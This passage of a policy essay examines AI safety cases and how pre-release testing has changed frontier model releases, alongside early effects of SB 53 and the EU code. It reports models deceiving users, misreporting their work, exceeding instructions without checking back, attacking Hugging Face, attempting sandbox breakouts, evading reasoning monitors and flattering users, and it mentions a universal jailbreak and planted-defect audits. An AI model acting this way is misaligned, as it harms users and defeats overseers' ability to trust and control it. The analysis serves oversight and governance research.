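A developer might claim, for example, that its model won't give criminals serious help with hacking. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would support that argument, provided the developer could also show that AISI had drawn out the model's full ability and that real targets are at least as hard to break into as Zero Energy. The argument fails for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the developer would have to rely on that model's safeguards. AISI's result doesn't show whether the safeguards work, because AISI had turned them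 off. The developer would need separate evidence that they do, and that thieves can't steal the model and run it without them.

Writing out the argument also exposes hidden assumptions. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 100, and a system that monitors accounts also misses one in 100. Only one in 10,000 gets past both if the two fail independently, but the figure could be close to one in 100 if the same trick defeats both. A reviewer who sees that the argument assumes independence can ask the developer to test it.

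A safety case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX, for example, wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in MCAS. The developer also writes the case and wants to release the model, so it may overlook dangers or leave them out. An independent reviewer can look for what is missing, but needs the same time and access as any other outside tester.

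A safety case also can't make up for missing evidence. If it assumes that a model will behave in use as it did in testing, but the model often recognises tests, the developer can't yet support that assumption. The developer could instead limit what the model can do, for instance by releasing it without internet access, so that the safety case depends less on the model's good behaviour. If the developer won't accept such limits, the reviewer at least knows which assumption is unsupported, and whoever has the power to stop the release can decide whether to take the risk.

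## What testing before release has changed at AI companies so far

Since April 2026, AI companies have cancelled one frontier model, delayed another and restricted a third after testing them. In all three cases, the company set the standard and made the decision itself. These cases show that tests can change a release, but they are much weaker evidence about what a law requiring tests would add.

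### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Jain also said it fell short in telling users what work it had done. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company saw high levels of deception and that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back.

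These two faults are worse together. If an agent deletes the wrong files and admits it, the user can restore them from a backup, but if the agent claims it did only what the user asked, the user may not find out until the backup is gone.

OpenAI's decision to give up its planned launch of GPT-6.1 is the strongest case on record, because the company also named the faults. It confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so a publicity exercise seems unlikely. The delay was modest, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, roughly two to seven weeks after the date planned for GPT-6.1. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. But nobody outside OpenAI can check how strict the requirements were, or whether the company would keep them if a rival were about to launch something better.

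### Models released late or to few customers

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to its *System Card* (7 April 2026), Anthropic therefore offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. A public version with more safeguards came later. *Behold Mythos!* describes the release of Fable 5 to paying customers and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners.

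The system card states that Anthropic's decision against a general release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, and concludes that those risks remained low. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed that policy would have had no reason to object to a general release.

Mythos Preview was also the first model that Anthropic reviewed for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. The review was very short, and Anthropic found some problems in its own safety processes only after staff had used the model.

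OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. In early August, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September it had concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI at first limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

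Tests caused only part of this delay. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which it discovered a week late. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the delay came partly from that pause and partly from extra safety work. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. This accident seems to have influenced the company about as much as its test results did.

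OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, while Sol refused 59 percent. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran both comparisons itself. Because Astra differs from Sol in many ways, the comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from fixing faults that earlier tests had found.

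The refusal rate is also less reassuring if attackers can try again. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would get past Astra 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). With Sol, it would be over 99 percent. OpenAI relies on other filters and account monitoring to catch people who keep trying.

Acting on the test results cost much more than getting them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring of OpenAI's models adds about 20 percent to computing. That is $20 million for every $100 million of monitored computing, or 20 times the price of a $1 million audit. OpenAI also found in tests that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning when instructed to do so.

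The same caution has spread across the industry, at least about models' hacking abilities. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable cyber models for vetted users. It calls these decisions independent, though each company knew what its rivals were doing.

### Faults that outside testers found

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described several faults they had fixed after outside groups found them. The groups were Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Britain's AISI; and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

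| Tester | What it examined | What it found | What the developer says it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | An early version of Claude Opus 4 | So much scheming and deception that Apollo advised against releasing that version | Further training before release |
| CAISI | ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online | Two security flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session, in an attack that worked about half the time | A repair within one business day |
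| AISI | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen weaknesses | Filters, software and enforcement of its rules |
| CAISI and AISI | Anthropic's safeguards against similar misuse | A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges | The structure of the safeguards |

Apollo's finding is the best example of a test before release, because Anthropic still had time to retrain the model. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the product after its launch, when customers had already been exposed to the flaws. AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards repeatedly from May 2025, so it had time to report a weakness and examine the repair. The four days it had with GPT-6.2 Astra would hardly be enough for that.

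These reports are more convincing than a company's account of its own caution, since an outsider found the fault and could test the repair. But they still come from the companies and reflect well on them. Outsiders can't tell what share of reported faults companies repair, because neither the number reported nor the number repaired is public. A clear fault in software is also easier to repair than a tendency to deceive, which may return in the next model.

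### The update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. It had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, then began withdrawing it on 28 April.

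In its account of the episode, OpenAI called the release the wrong decision. None of its tests before release measured flattery. The company had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward an answer for being agreeable. It promised to be willing to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if it couldn't quantify them, to add a trial phase with volunteers, and to start testing for flattery. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later, over the model's behaviour, is consistent with the first promise. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), by December 2026 the company was combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

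A regulator relying on OpenAI's tests would have approved the update. The only useful warning came from people who had used the model freely, which is a good reason to include open-ended testing in an audit. But OpenAI released the update despite that warning, so better testing alone would not have been enough.

OpenAI could undo the mistake in days because it runs the model on its own computers. It could not have done so with an open-weight model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, recognised this in July 2025 when he postponed the release of one for more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Before releasing the model that August, OpenAI trained copies of it for misuse to see how dangerous they could become.

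### How much was voluntary

No authority ordered any of these delays or repairs. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also began rewriting its framework just as Astra approached the Critical threshold. The changes may well have made the framework stricter, but OpenAI could also loosen its rules at such a moment.

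Companies facing similar dangers have made different choices. In August OpenAI paused some model work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had no way to judge. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had reasons to look responsible and to keep releasing products.

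It is also impossible to observe what would have happened if the same model had been released without tests. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra, users might have suffered serious losses, or they might have complained for a week until OpenAI fixed it. Staff might also have noticed the faults during ordinary use, without any formal test. The cancellation shows that the test results mattered to OpenAI, but not how much harm the public avoided.

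Not everything OpenAI does under its safety framework is strictly voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, so breaking a promise in it can be illegal. But OpenAI now has two frameworks, and the law's effect depends on which is binding. OpenAI wrote the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match SB 53 and the EU code of practice. It keeps the older one for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If only the new framework is binding, OpenAI could abandon a stricter promise in the old one without breaking that part of SB 53.

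### Early signs from SB 53 and the EU code

The new laws have had some visible effect on what companies write and test. The EU code requires signatories to assess four risks for every leading model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, but its new framework covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic had outside testers examine Mythos Preview for the same four risks. The code probably influenced this choice of risks, though both companies were already testing for some of them.

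Researchers disagree about how far the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI went beyond what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in a late draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the final code went far beyond industry practice, noting that hardly any company had defined how much risk it would accept.

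Both can be right, because if five companies out of 12 promise something similar, seven do not, and a passage in a document doesn't show how thoroughly a company does the work. The code requires signatories to define acceptable risk before they decide on a release, so researchers could look for an effect by comparing how many did so in 2024 with how many do now. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only in limited circumstances, so the EU's AI Office is better placed to make this comparison than anyone outside it.

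The report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues mainly advises California on how to carry out the law. The law has a serious flaw as an experiment for informing later rules, because it began to apply to all the leading American developers at the same time.

Some of the larger changes go beyond what these laws require. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That summer's accidents are a more likely cause of this proposal than SB 53, since OpenAI had spent the previous weeks responding to them.

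### Studies that could measure the effect

Comparing places that adopt a law at different times, the usual way to measure its effect, won't work well for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have different start dates, but they regulate the same few developers, which mostly sell the same models everywhere. Once California's law changes how a developer tests, New York has no unaffected version to compare. CSET makes a similar point about Europe, where it says companies are unlikely to build separate versions for different jurisdictions because training a leading model costs so much.

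The EU's high-risk rules offer a better opportunity to study the effects of regulation. They begin eight months earlier for stand-alone systems than for AI in regulated products, and they cover many more companies. If serious faults among new stand-alone systems fell from 10 in 100 to 6 when the rules began, while faults among the other products fell from 8 to 7 over the same months, the comparison would suggest that one point of the improvement would have happened anyway and that the law caused the other three. Makers could distort the result by rushing weak products out before the deadline, since systems already on sale are exempt. The study would also provide little evidence about frontier models.

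A regulator could randomly assign releases to brief or deep audits. It would have to randomise releases rather than developers, because there are too few developers to divide into two groups. Suppose serious faults emerge after 40 percent of releases with a brief audit and 20 percent of those with a deep one. Researchers would need about 80 releases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If five developers each made eight releases a year, the study would take four years, and the audits might have changed completely by then. A developer might also apply what it learned from a deep audit to its next release, which would make the two groups more alike.

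Planting faults in models would be a faster way to test audits than waiting for accidents, and it wouldn't require releasing a dangerous model. Researchers could train copies of a model to hide a known defect, give them to auditors with different amounts of time and access, and count how many defects each group found. This would measure only whether auditors can find planted faults, and real ones may be harder to spot, but it would still show whether paying for a deeper audit helps auditors find more.

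Counting incidents before and after a law takes effect is the simplest way to measure its effect on safety, but also the easiest to get wrong. If real incidents fall from 100 to 80 a year but better monitoring raises the share that companies detect from 20 to 50 percent, the recorded number will double from 20 to 40. The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes OpenAI's decision to pause a model as a precaution. A researcher who counted every entry as an accident would treat this precaution as evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

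Researchers could avoid the detection problem by searching old and new records with the same method, then dividing the number of incidents they find by the number of tasks the models performed. Anthropic's search of 481 million records after its cybersecurity incidents suggests this is practical. Developers would have to keep the records for years and let someone else search them.
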